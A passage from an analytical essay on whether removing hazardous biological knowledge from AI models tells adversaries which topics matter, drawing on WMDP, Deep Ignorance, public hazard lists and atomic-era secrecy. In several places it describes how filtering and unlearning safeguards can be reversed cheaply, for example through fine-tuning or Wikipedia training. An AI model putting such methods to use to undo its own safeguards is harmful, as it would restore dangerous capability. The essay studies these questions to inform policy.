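Public test questions give an outsider a way to confirm that knowledge was removed, but a model can do fairly well on the WMDP biology questions without the knowledge they are supposed to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also showed three language models the four possible answers without the question, and the models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three models chose correctly.

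On the 868 biosecurity questions that remained after those 405 were set aside, the researchers' unfiltered model answered 42.97% correctly and a strongly filtered one 35.37%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two models scored 44.92% and 43.21%. The filtered model was about 8 percentage points worse on biosecurity than on general knowledge, and the unfiltered model about 2 points worse. The 8-point gap is small compared with the 21 to 46 points that Chen and colleagues found after unlearning with RMU, although the models and question sets differ. Someone who ran the public tests on the filtered model alone might well see the gap as an unintended weakness.

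The contrast would be larger in a model with more knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model soon after it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions. A strong model that scored 80% on everything except biosecurity would stand out much more.

### The WMDP forget set

The questions measure knowledge but are too few to define it for a filter or an unlearning method. WMDP therefore also includes a forget set of 24,453 scientific papers, including some used to write the biology questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology for models to retain. All of the papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

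Anyone can read WMDP's public questions, but researchers must register to download the forget set. WMDP's makers have not published the keywords they used to keep its subjects out of the general biology papers, or said which paper each question came from. The individual papers are not secret, but registration protects the experts' judgement that these papers, out of the millions in PubMed, lie closest to hazardous knowledge.

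That selection would help an adversary who knew the field but did not want to search it. It is less useful as a clue to what experts fear most, because the experts chose the papers for their proxy knowledge. Somebody who obtained the whole forget set would have a large reading list on six topics that are already public.

### The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues made their own keyword list and published part of it. They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from the forget set and extract scientific terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text. They then asked it whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the forget-set papers rather than the general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and they flagged any document containing two or more of them.

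The paper lists a random sample of 100 terms. About 30 name a particular organism or group of organisms, or a gene, strain, disease or engineered version of one. The other 70 are general vocabulary, with 25 for laboratory materials, methods, software or databases and 45 from immunology, medicine and general biology. A few terms are hard to classify, so these counts could shift by several either way.

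If the sample is typical, between about 1,300 and 2,400 of the 6,178 terms are specific, which is too many to direct anyone to a small set of hazards. A specific term is also not necessarily hazardous, since the sample includes animal diseases and engineered viruses used in medicine. The language model was supposed to reject terms unrelated to biological risk, but it evidently accepted many everyday laboratory terms.

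The way the researchers built the list also limits what a reader could infer from it. They selected terms that were common in the forget set and less common in general biology, and did not rank them by danger. A virus with a large scientific literature will therefore tend to contribute more terms than an obscure one, whatever the risk. Even the complete list would reveal only roughly what the forget set covers, which is six topics already named in public. A list of a few dozen terms that experts had written by hand for things they feared would reveal more, because its short length would suggest that every entry mattered.

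The keyword list caught about 98% of the labelled test documents on the target subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. That share is probably much lower for web text, because more than a third of the test documents were on the target subject. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. When the researchers ran the flagged documents through their classifier and removed only those it rated more likely than not to be on the subject, they removed 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight out of nine documents that the keyword list removed were irrelevant.

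Overfiltering of this kind removes some harmless knowledge, though the researchers saw little effect on general tests. It also obscures which knowledge they consider hazardous. The keyword list removed about 34 million of the collection's 410 million documents, and the few that worried the researchers are scattered among millions of ordinary texts on medicine and biology.

A published classifier would reveal more than the keyword list because an outsider could use it to score any text, including text on subjects that appear on no list. The classifier in this project was trained on WMDP's proxy papers and would mostly reproduce their six topics. One trained on a company's private assessment of real hazards would reveal much more about that assessment, and this would not be obvious from its size or format to the people deciding whether to release it.

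### How much the withheld documents protect

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter removed but published nearly all the related material. On Hugging Face, they offer the WMDP biology questions sorted by topic and the complete unfiltered datasets for both stages of training. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the model card for the unfiltered model, lists 18 models, most with copies saved at intervals during training, and links to the project's code.

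The withheld documents are thus part of a public dataset, and the researchers are keeping back only the information about which ones they are. The Hugging Face collection includes neither the keyword list nor the trained classifier, but the researchers say they have released their filtering code. If that code includes all 6,178 terms, an outsider can identify the removed documents from public material, and withholding them only makes this take more work.

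Even then, the harm would be limited. Someone looking for material on the six topics would do better with the WMDP forget set, which experts selected, than with millions of mostly irrelevant web pages. A more plausible reason for withholding the documents is that a filter aimed at proxy knowledge could also have caught some documents that are hazardous in themselves, though the researchers mention only caution.

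O'Brien and colleagues felt able to publish so much else because proxy knowledge is "not unsafe in itself". A developer who filters for real hazards cannot rely on that reasoning. The objection therefore hardly applies to the most thoroughly documented removal, which gives no reason to think that an equally detailed account of a real hazard filter would be harmless.

Maiwald and colleagues published exact rules for deciding which proteins belonged to each group, along with enough detail to repeat the study, but withheld their models, their filtered and removed data, and their code for further training. They cite Bostrom's paper on information hazards and say that their main finding could be one, since it shows how few resources others would need to reverse a common safeguard. The table compares the three projects.

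| | Li and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Six biology topics named, others deliberately left out | The same six topics | Six nested groups of viral proteins |
| Tests | Questions public, without the most hazardous | The same biology questions, sorted by topic | Public benchmarks and held-out proteins |
| Selection rules | Keyword list unpublished | 100 of 6,178 keywords printed, method described | Published in detail |
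| Removed material | Forget set available on registration | Withheld, but the unfiltered data are public | Withheld, but drawn from public databases |
| Models | Public | Public, including the unfiltered one | Withheld |

The first two columns also show that one group may publish the kind of information another withheld. WMDP's creators withheld their keywords, but a different team derived a new list from the same papers and published a sample of it. A developer who shares a forget set with registered researchers cannot be sure how much of it they will publish.

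### Whether a description helps to restore what was removed

A description could also matter to someone who already has a subject in mind and wants a model that knows about it. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much further training it takes to restore missing knowledge to protein models. They trained models that had never seen viral proteins on those proteins, and counted a model as restored when it performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

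Models of all sizes recovered on the two main tests. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, recovery on the harder test took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100, a chip commonly used for training AI. The researchers put the cost at 47 to 79 dollars. Smaller models cost less, and almost anyone could afford even the highest figure. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

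The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing suitable data. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public. Someone who read the names of the excluded viruses in a model card would have almost enough information to know which sequences to get. However, anyone who wants the model to handle a particular virus will look for data on it whether or not the developer has announced that it was excluded. Restoration is cheap in this setting, and the announcement contributes very little beyond saving them a test of whether the model is deficient.

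The study measures performance on scientific tasks, and no benchmark yet relates a better score on viral proteins to a greater ability to do harm. The researchers also used one model design and trained each model only once, so their exact figures may not apply to ESM3-open or Evo 2.

Text suitable for training a language model on a hazardous subject is harder to collect than protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that recovering the lost performance through one of the attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, which trained a filtered model on the WMDP forget set, would cost about 50 dollars in computing. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end of the attack, so 50 dollars would have bought only a partial recovery. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has a forget set like WMDP's,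 which took experts to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited high-quality data, and hope only that it is enough against people who lack such data.

When computing is this cheap, data become the main obstacle, so more detailed disclosures matter more. An attacker who knows only the name of a domain still has to collect nearly all of the data. Keywords or a classifier would speed this up, and the removed documents would largely complete the collection, at least if the filter had been more precise than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

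Someone who had the removed documents might not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers in the forget set. Without the summaries, their filtered models scored little better than chance. Given the relevant summary, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. By the same reasoning, publishing the removed documents would be a risk largely independent of the model.

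Some recovery is possible without knowing what the developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered language models further on Wikipedia articles, but the models' biosecurity scores did not improve.

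Unlearned language models are different again, because much of the knowledge may still be in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same Wikipedia training to models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on forget-set text. The protection quickly stopped working, even though the Wikipedia text was unrelated to biological threats. An attacker with such a model needs neither the removed documents nor a description of them. Detailed descriptions are therefore most useful against filtered language models, whose missing knowledge has to come from outside.

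## How much public hazard lists already disclose

An outsider can notice that a model has had knowledge removed, and identify the topic, without learning anything new. Claim 3 is that the adversary did not already know that experts considered the topic dangerous, but much expert opinion on this is public. Governments name dangerous organisms and chemicals in regulations, AI developers announce which capabilities worry them, and independent testers describe what they test for.

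### Official lists of organisms and chemicals

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer biological agents and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The program publishes the whole list so that laboratories know what the rules cover. According to the program's *About Us* page, the list has 63 entries, and officials review it at least every two years. In December 2020 the program gave the number as 67, so the reviews do lead to changes.

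Most entries in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* name a particular species or toxin, and some specify a subtype or an engineered form. The program also publishes exclusions, many for weakened strains, so a reader can learn which versions of an organism worry officials less.

In 2012 the program added a top category to the list, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Fifteen of the 63 entries are now in Tier 1, so an adversary could get a government's shortlist of the worst agents from one web page. Nineteen of the 63 are diseases of livestock or crops that the Department of Agriculture regulates alone, so a place on the list does not always mean a direct threat to people.

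The Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, publishes a longer list, the *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), which has 103 entries and another seven on a warning list. It has no equivalent of Tier 1, but one note explains that an organism on the warning list is common everywhere and deserves special caution because past weapons programs acquired it. A technical note names nine properties, such as transmissibility, that genetic changes could alter to make an organism more useful for causing deliberate harm. The Australia Group also has lists for plant diseases, chemical ingredients and two kinds of equipment.

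In March 2026, the Australia Group's members dropped a virus from their *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control*, leaving its number in place with a note that they had removed the item. The 2023 edition is also online, so anyone can compare the two and find the missing name. Successive versions of a model allow the same kind of comparison, but making it takes technical skill. Removal from the list also means roughly the opposite of removal from a model, since the members were presumably less worried about the virus than before.

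For chemicals, the main public source is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members. Its *Annex on Chemicals*, available from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty, sorts chemicals into three schedules and explains the criteria for each. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with high potential for use as weapons and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities, some of which have a history as weapons. The schedules therefore rank chemicals by industrial need as well as danger.

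Some entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) schedules cover whole families of chemicals. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority CWC gives a total of 2,236 individual scheduled chemicals that members had declared by the end of 2023. Readers do not need much chemistry to follow the schedules, because the OPCW has published an annotated version for diplomats, *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

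### Categories of dangerous research

American research policy used to rely on named agents too. COGR, an association of research universities, describes an earlier policy that covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The policy that replaced it covered over 80 agents and toxins and nine experimental outcomes, according to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*.

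*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both in July 2026. Officials describe this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The policy names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it spread, and bars federal funding for research likely to achieve one of them with serious consequences for society. The outcomes apply to a very broad range of biological agents, listed or not. Officials sometimes publicise a danger before it is known to exist. For example, a footnote extends one of the outcomes to a class of organism that nobody is known to have created.

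This change makes the line between listed and unlisted hazards less clear. Researchers and their institutions must now judge each project, and a federal review body advises on the ones that might qualify. It will publish its recommendations every year but leave out details that could compromise national security. The general kinds of dangerous research are therefore public, but some judgements about particular projects will not be. The policy also includes information hazards among the negative consequences that can make research unacceptable.

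### What developers and testers publish

AI developers' safety frameworks are much less specific than the official lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers offensive hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An adversary who read both would learn that OpenAI worries about biology, but not which parts of it.

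However, developers often update their statements. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. These announcements confirm that the companies' specialists still take the broad domains seriously. The announcements may omit some of what the companies know, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on publishing and redacting its risk reports.

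Independent testers go into more detail. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. On the virology test, the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The testers also measured whether it could help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, so the public report discloses a far narrower concern than "biology".

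Refusals are also public evidence of what a developer considers hazardous, since anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it about many subjects and note which questions it declines. When SecureBio tried the DNA-screening tasks on three configurations with the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public service, all three refused every request. An early variant without the separate biological filters refused only 2.1% of requests, until OpenAI supplied an update that refused them all. A refusal may therefore depend on the version and the surrounding software as well as on how dangerous the developer thinks the topic is. Refusals that are consistent across versions are better evidence of the developer's concerns.

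### What the lists leave out

Public lists sometimes deliberately omit dangers that experts know about. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, describe a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about it by the 1990s but did not try to include it in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They wanted to protect their intelligence sources, and they feared that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help it spread. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 without listing the class.

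A former Soviet chemist later published the chemical structures in a book. Attackers used one of the agents in Salisbury, England, in 2018. In November 2019 the treaty's members finally added two of the known families and one compound from a third to Schedule 1. The listing took effect in June 2020, as OPCW (2019) had announced.

For more than 25 years, the schedules omitted something that several governments considered a serious danger. Those governments evidently believed that listing it publicly would add to the risk, and critics make a similar argument about removing hazardous knowledge from models. The governments' silence did not prevent the Salisbury attack, and it is impossible to know whether it prevented others.

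Information can also become public through routine administration. The treaty organisation did not disclose the details of a Russian proposal to add further chemicals, but the US Department of Commerce revealed them when it asked the public how the proposed additions might affect business.

A topic missing from official lists may still be easy to find elsewhere. In an article that anyone can read, Costanzi and Koblentz point out chemical families that the schedules still omit. The extra information a removal gives away therefore has to be measured against everything an adversary could realistically find, not just official lists. But fewer people will come across a passage in a specialist article than an entry in a treaty.

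Public lists may name a category of hazard without naming the most dangerous item in it. The seven outcomes in the American research policy and the 63 select agents make 441 possible combinations of an agent with an outcome. Some make no sense (a toxin, for instance, cannot spread from person to person). The agents and outcomes are all public, but the policy does not identify which combinations experts consider most feasible. A developer who removed all of virology would reveal nothing about that, but one who removed a single combination would single it out from several hundred.

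The lists also give little indication of how a developer would rank the items. Tier 1 only divides the select agents into a group of 15 and a group of 48. If a developer removed just five of the 15, an observer could easily be wrong to infer that it considered those five the most hazardous. The developer may have chosen them because forget sets for them already existed, which is often why researchers choose the WMDP topics.

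Finally, a name can stay on a list out of habit, so removing knowledge of it from a new model would be fresh evidence that the developer still considered it dangerous enough to pay for the removal. This adds little for the select agents, which officials review every two years, or for the Australia Group's list, which members revised in 2026. It could add more for a topic that experts last discussed publicly long ago.

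### A calculation with invented numbers

How much a removal reveals beyond the public lists depends on how predictable it was. Suppose biology contains 200 topics a developer might remove, of which 40 are on public lists. The developer removes 28 of the listed topics and two of the 160 unlisted ones. An observer who knows these rates, but not which topics the developer chose, gives each listed topic a 70% chance of removal (28 in 40) and each unlisted topic a 1.25% chance (2 in 160).

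In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and an event that was certain to happen carries none. The same formula can measure how much an observer gains from learning what the developer did with each topic.

| What the observer learns about a topic | Number of topics | Probability beforehand | Bits per topic |
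|---|---|---|---|
| Listed and removed | 28 | 70% | 0.5 |
| Listed and kept | 12 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Unlisted and removed | 2 | 1.25% | 6.3 |
| Unlisted and kept | 158 | 98.75% | 0.02 |

An observer who sees that a listed topic was removed gains less than one bit of information, because its removal was already more likely than not. The removal of an unlisted topic had a probability slightly below 1 in 64, so seeing it provides slightly more than six bits. If the observer already knows that the developer removes exactly the topics on the public list, seeing that a listed topic was removed provides no information.

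The result also depends on whether the observer has read the public lists. Someone who knew only that the developer had removed 30 of 200 topics would give each topic a 15% chance of removal, so learning that a particular topic was removed would give them 2.7 bits of information. Knowing the lists reduces this to 0.5 bits for a listed topic but raises it to 6.3 bits for an unlisted one.

Bits measure how surprising a disclosure is, not how much harm it could cause. If a badly designed filter removed the history of cheese-making, an observer who discovered this would gain 6.3 bits of information that couldn't help them hurt anyone. Half a bit about a listed weapon could matter more if it settled an adversary's doubts about whether to pursue that weapon.

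The calculation favors the observer by assuming that they can see every removal perfectly. Suppose instead that the observer has to test the model for gaps, and that the test flags 95% of the removed topics. It also flags 5% of the others, because models are weak on some subjects that nobody removed. About 98% of the flags on listed topics would be correct. On the unlisted topics, the observer should expect about two correct flags and eight false ones. Narrowing 160 unlisted topics to ten would help an adversary, but most of the ten would be a waste of time. The observer would also need a complete list of the 200 topics, which no real adversary has.

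### How far the defenders' reply goes

When a developer's removals follow public lists, the fact that the topics are already public is a very strong reply to the concern that the model advertises them. A government page names the agents in plain text and marks the worst ones, and reading it takes minutes. An adversary seeking the same information from a model would have to ask it many questions, and would probably get an uncertain answer about a broad domain. The official lists are also better evidence of what is dangerous, because a gap in a model may come from careless filtering or a lack of training data. The lists are no less informative when the base model is public.

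The developer would not necessarily reveal less by leaving the knowledge in. A model that refuses questions about a topic also shows that its developer considers the topic sensitive, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals and get answers. Defenders of unlearning can fairly ask critics to compare an unlearned model with one that refuses, since that is the realistic alternative.

The reply assumes that the adversary has read the public lists or would read them before examining a model. That is reasonable for someone with the skill to compare two models, who could also find the lists with a search engine. It is less reasonable for someone who only hears about a removal in the news, to whom even a listed topic could be new. Claim 3 therefore fails for most informed adversaries when the removal follows public lists, though not for everyone.

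The reply does not cover removals based on a developer's private judgement. A developer might remove an area that WMDP's specialists thought unsafe to name, or a narrow item that it considered the worst in a listed category. Such a removal would reveal information that the public lists do not contain. None of the official lists described above covers computer security, so a developer who removed a specific hacking technique could not rely on them either.

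Even if most of a developer's removals are on public lists, the few that aren't can account for much of what the release discloses. In the invented example, 28 of the 30 removed topics were listed and the average removal carried only 0.9 bits, but the two unlisted topics accounted for nearly half of the total. Someone defending the release on the grounds that public lists already disclose the removals would have to show that each removed topic was already public at the same level of detail. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the large developers have not published precise accounts of what they filter.

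## Whether drawing attention to a danger changes what adversaries do

Even when an adversary learns something new from a removal, the danger increases only if the adversary then acts differently (claim 4). No published case appears to describe anyone who chose a weapon because a language model lacked knowledge of it. Better evidence comes from older attempts to keep science secret, especially during the American atomic bomb project. Soviet readers seem to have noticed that secrecy at least twice.

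### The missing papers on fission

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Their colleagues were already speculating about a chain reaction in uranium, but most thought a practical use was far off, and in 1941 the war halted Soviet nuclear research. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov could not persuade his colleagues or government officials to resume the research. He then found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own program.

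American scientists did withhold papers during the war, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement calling for the release of that research. In a 1990 letter to Physics Today, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, the physicist Abraham Pais adds that Flyorov found no mention of fission in British or German journals either.

Flyorov's experience supports claims 1 and 2, since he noticed the suppression and identified its subject. But he was unusually well placed to do so because he knew the field, could compare recent journal issues with older ones, and had reason to expect foreign physicists to respond to his own discovery. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, later recalled that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building one. (His remark comes from a book by Herbert York, quoted on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science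 Books.) Flyorov was confirming a suspicion about a subject he already cared about. Someone who knew nothing about fission could have read the same journals without noticing that anything was missing.

He already thought fission deserved urgent attention, but he learned from the silence that foreign governments thought so too, which is the kind of new information claim 3 requires.

It is harder to tell whether the silence changed what the Soviet government did. Flyorov had already written to the official who represented science on the State Defense Committee, and complained to Stalin that he got no answer. The missing papers made him intensify lobbying he had already begun. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, and information about a German project. According to the New York Review of Books, this intelligence made Stalin think seriously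 about resuming nuclear research, and it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

Other accounts also suggest that the Soviet government relied mainly on its spies. A scholarly review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, first drew Stalin's attention to the American and British plans in early 1942. Scientific Russia's birthday article, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says that Flyorov returned from the front only in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Golovin, in a 1989 interview that Pais summarises, thought Flyorov's letter might have played some role. The silence was enough to move Flyorov, but he lacked the government's resources.

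### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project. The army printed about a thousand copies, and Princeton University Press published a revised edition in September. Most of the changes were cosmetic, but the new edition left out a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had very nearly stopped the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford from working. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had considered this a borderline secret even before the first edition was published.

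A Russian translation appeared in January 1946. It mostly followed the Princeton edition but included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the translation in 1948 and concluded that at least one technically trained Soviet reader had gone through the report in great detail, and that the Americans had to assume the information was no longer secret.

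This is good evidence for claims 1 and 2, because anyone who notices that a single sentence is missing can also see exactly what it was about. Claim 3 is weaker, because Soviet readers already had the sentence in the August edition, and a British edition of 1945 apparently kept it. The deletion could only add emphasis, by suggesting that somebody in the American government regretted that one sentence, though such emphasis can still be an attention hazard.

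The Russian text does not prove that the emphasis mattered. The translators may have started from the August edition and unthinkingly kept the sentence when they updated the rest. Even if they noticed the deletion and restored the sentence deliberately, that would not show that an engineer changed a reactor because of it. The leaders of the Soviet project also had better sources, including detailed reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for them.

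The information the Americans left in the Smyth Report probably helped more than the sentence they removed. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear weapons program, called the report's details invaluable to any country starting atomic work. He thought nothing was more important in a large research effort than knowing in advance which approaches could succeed. Soviet scientists used the report, along with secret information, to choose between routes.

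The officials who prepared the report had tried to limit this kind of help. Among other things, they allowed information that competent scientists already knew or could deduce, and information that a team of 15 could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. They were in effect estimating the marginal signal. Critics objected that Groves was guarding the details but giving away the overall picture, which could serve as a roadmap. A similar disagreement is possible about models, because a gap that covers a whole domain reveals no details but might still suggest to an adversary where to start.

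### Curiosity and capability

Princeton University Press eventually sold more than 126,000 copies of the Smyth Report, which spent about three months on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Very few of those readers could have helped build a bomb. The Russian edition had a print run of only about 30,000, but many copies went to scientists and engineers in the Soviet bomb project.

One Russian copy reached a prison camp, where the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, which historians treat with some caution, he describes lecturing on it to about ten attentive prisoners in the Butyrskaya prison, using an empty cigarette packet as a blackboard. One of them, an expert on the biological effects of radiation, filled in some of the parts Solzhenitsyn had forgotten, but none of the prisoners could use what they learned.

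The popular Streisand effect mostly concerns people who are only curious. Those who looked up the photograph of Barbra Streisand's house because of her lawsuit had nothing more to do once they had seen it. Someone who hears that a model lacks certain biological knowledge and then reads about the subject has barely started on anything dangerous, and nearly everyone will stop there. Page views and downloads can show that suppression attracts interest, but they are poor evidence that it leads to attacks.

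Publicity may still matter, because it raises the chance that the news will reach one of the few people who could use it. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass harm and has the skill to do it. A technical appendix with 500 readers would almost certainly reach none of them, while a news story with ten million readers would reach about ten, though most of them might learn nothing new from it.

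### Suppression that nobody noticed

The remembered cases are a biased sample, because when suppression works, outsiders do not notice it and there is usually no story to tell. Flyorov's letter is famous because he guessed correctly. Scientific Russia attributes his access to the foreign journals to a quirk of fate, so he could easily have missed the suppression. APS News describes a large body of withheld wartime research, most of which has no comparable story.

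An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a government suppresses 1,000 facts, and outsiders notice 20 of them and act on four. Historians who hear only about the 20 will conclude that one suppression in five prompts somebody to act, when the true rate is one in 250.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a capable adversary has good reason to hide what it has noticed. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. If a program can conceal its purpose from its own staff, it can also conceal what first drew it to a particular agent. Some suppressions may therefore have backfired without outsiders learning of it.

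The historical cases can show that capable people sometimes notice suppression and respond to it, but not how often. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to start from the suppressors' records. For example, one could list all the papers that American physicists withheld during the war, then search foreign archives for signs that anyone noticed their absence. The same approach could work for language models if developers kept confidential records of everything they removed, including removals that nobody commented on.

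### From knowing to doing

The Soviet bomb project also illustrates how much work remains after an adversary has chosen a goal. Stalin approved a project in 1942, but it stayed small until he authorized a crash program after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. By then Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union still needed four years to test one, about as long as the Americans had taken. It had to find uranium, purify large quantities of graphite, and build reactors and factories with prison labor.

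Soviet scientists could not fully trust their information. Beria feared that the secret reports from England were planted, and the Soviet designers checked Fuchs's description by repeating the work themselves. Early ideas about the hydrogen bomb that Fuchs passed on were misleading. Pais remembered Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, hoping that Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, because that would set them back several years. An adversary who infers a topic from a gap in a model has much less information than the Soviets had, and the developer may have been wrong about the danger.

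A biological attack also takes much more than information. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, said in an October 2026 interview that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it.

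Her mention of motivation matters for claim 4 because a visible removal could at most make someone more interested, whereas most research on AI and weapons is about whether a model can make someone more skilled. Guerra said it is difficult to assess whether a model might motivate a person to cause harm, and to test the risk from beginning to end. In her view, model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program. Such a state is also unlikely to need a gap in a model to know what to work on.

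*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how far a beginner can get with a goal and a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

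The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on this measure. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, a decrease, to 2.62 times.

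The earlier stages showed clearer signs of help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, however, the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

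Hong and colleagues designed the trial to compare two sources of help, but the low success rate in both groups is more useful for claim 4. The organisers told all 153 participants exactly what to achieve, which is more than anyone could learn from a gap in a model, and supplied the laboratory and an inventory that contained the right materials. Only nine, about 6%, finished the core sequence. Pointing a novice to a topic evidently does not get them very far within eight weeks. A real adversary could take longer, recruit an experienced colleague, or pick an easier goal, so this rate does not apply directly outside the trial.

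Language models made a larger difference on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to them raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, where novices with and without language models did about equally well. Together, the two studies suggest that models are better at helping novices produce correct answers than at helping them carry out experiments.

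Newer models are stronger than the ones in the laboratory trial, so its results may understate what a novice could do now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests clearly placed the company's 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the company can no longer give this assurance for its current models. If models make it easier to act on knowledge, finding out which topics are dangerous becomes more useful to an adversary. An adversary can also notice what one model doesn't know and ask a stronger model about it. Because nobody can recall open weights, the stronger model might appear years after the release.

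### Switching from one plan to another

A removal might divert an existing adversary from a different plan rather than create a new adversary. Whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how the two plans compare. In the treasure-hunt example, suppose that Ned usually collects lost coins on the beach and reliably finds $10 a day. The prize at the windmill is worth $20,000, but it is behind a locked door that he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. If the town's model leads him to the windmill, he will almost certainly go home with nothing, yet his average takings double to $20. If his chance of getting in were 1 in 10,000, his average would fall to $2, and the town would be better off for having distracted him.

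An adversary who gives up a crude but workable plan for an ambitious biological one could likewise become less likely to hurt anyone, though the expected harm could rise or fall depending on the odds that the new plan succeeds. Claim 4 can therefore be true without the removal increasing the overall risk. Critics of removal would reply that the worst biological hazards could do so much harm that even a tiny chance of success is too high. This is a good point, but the objection then depends on how difficult the biological plan is, which better models could change.

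### How capable users respond to restrictions

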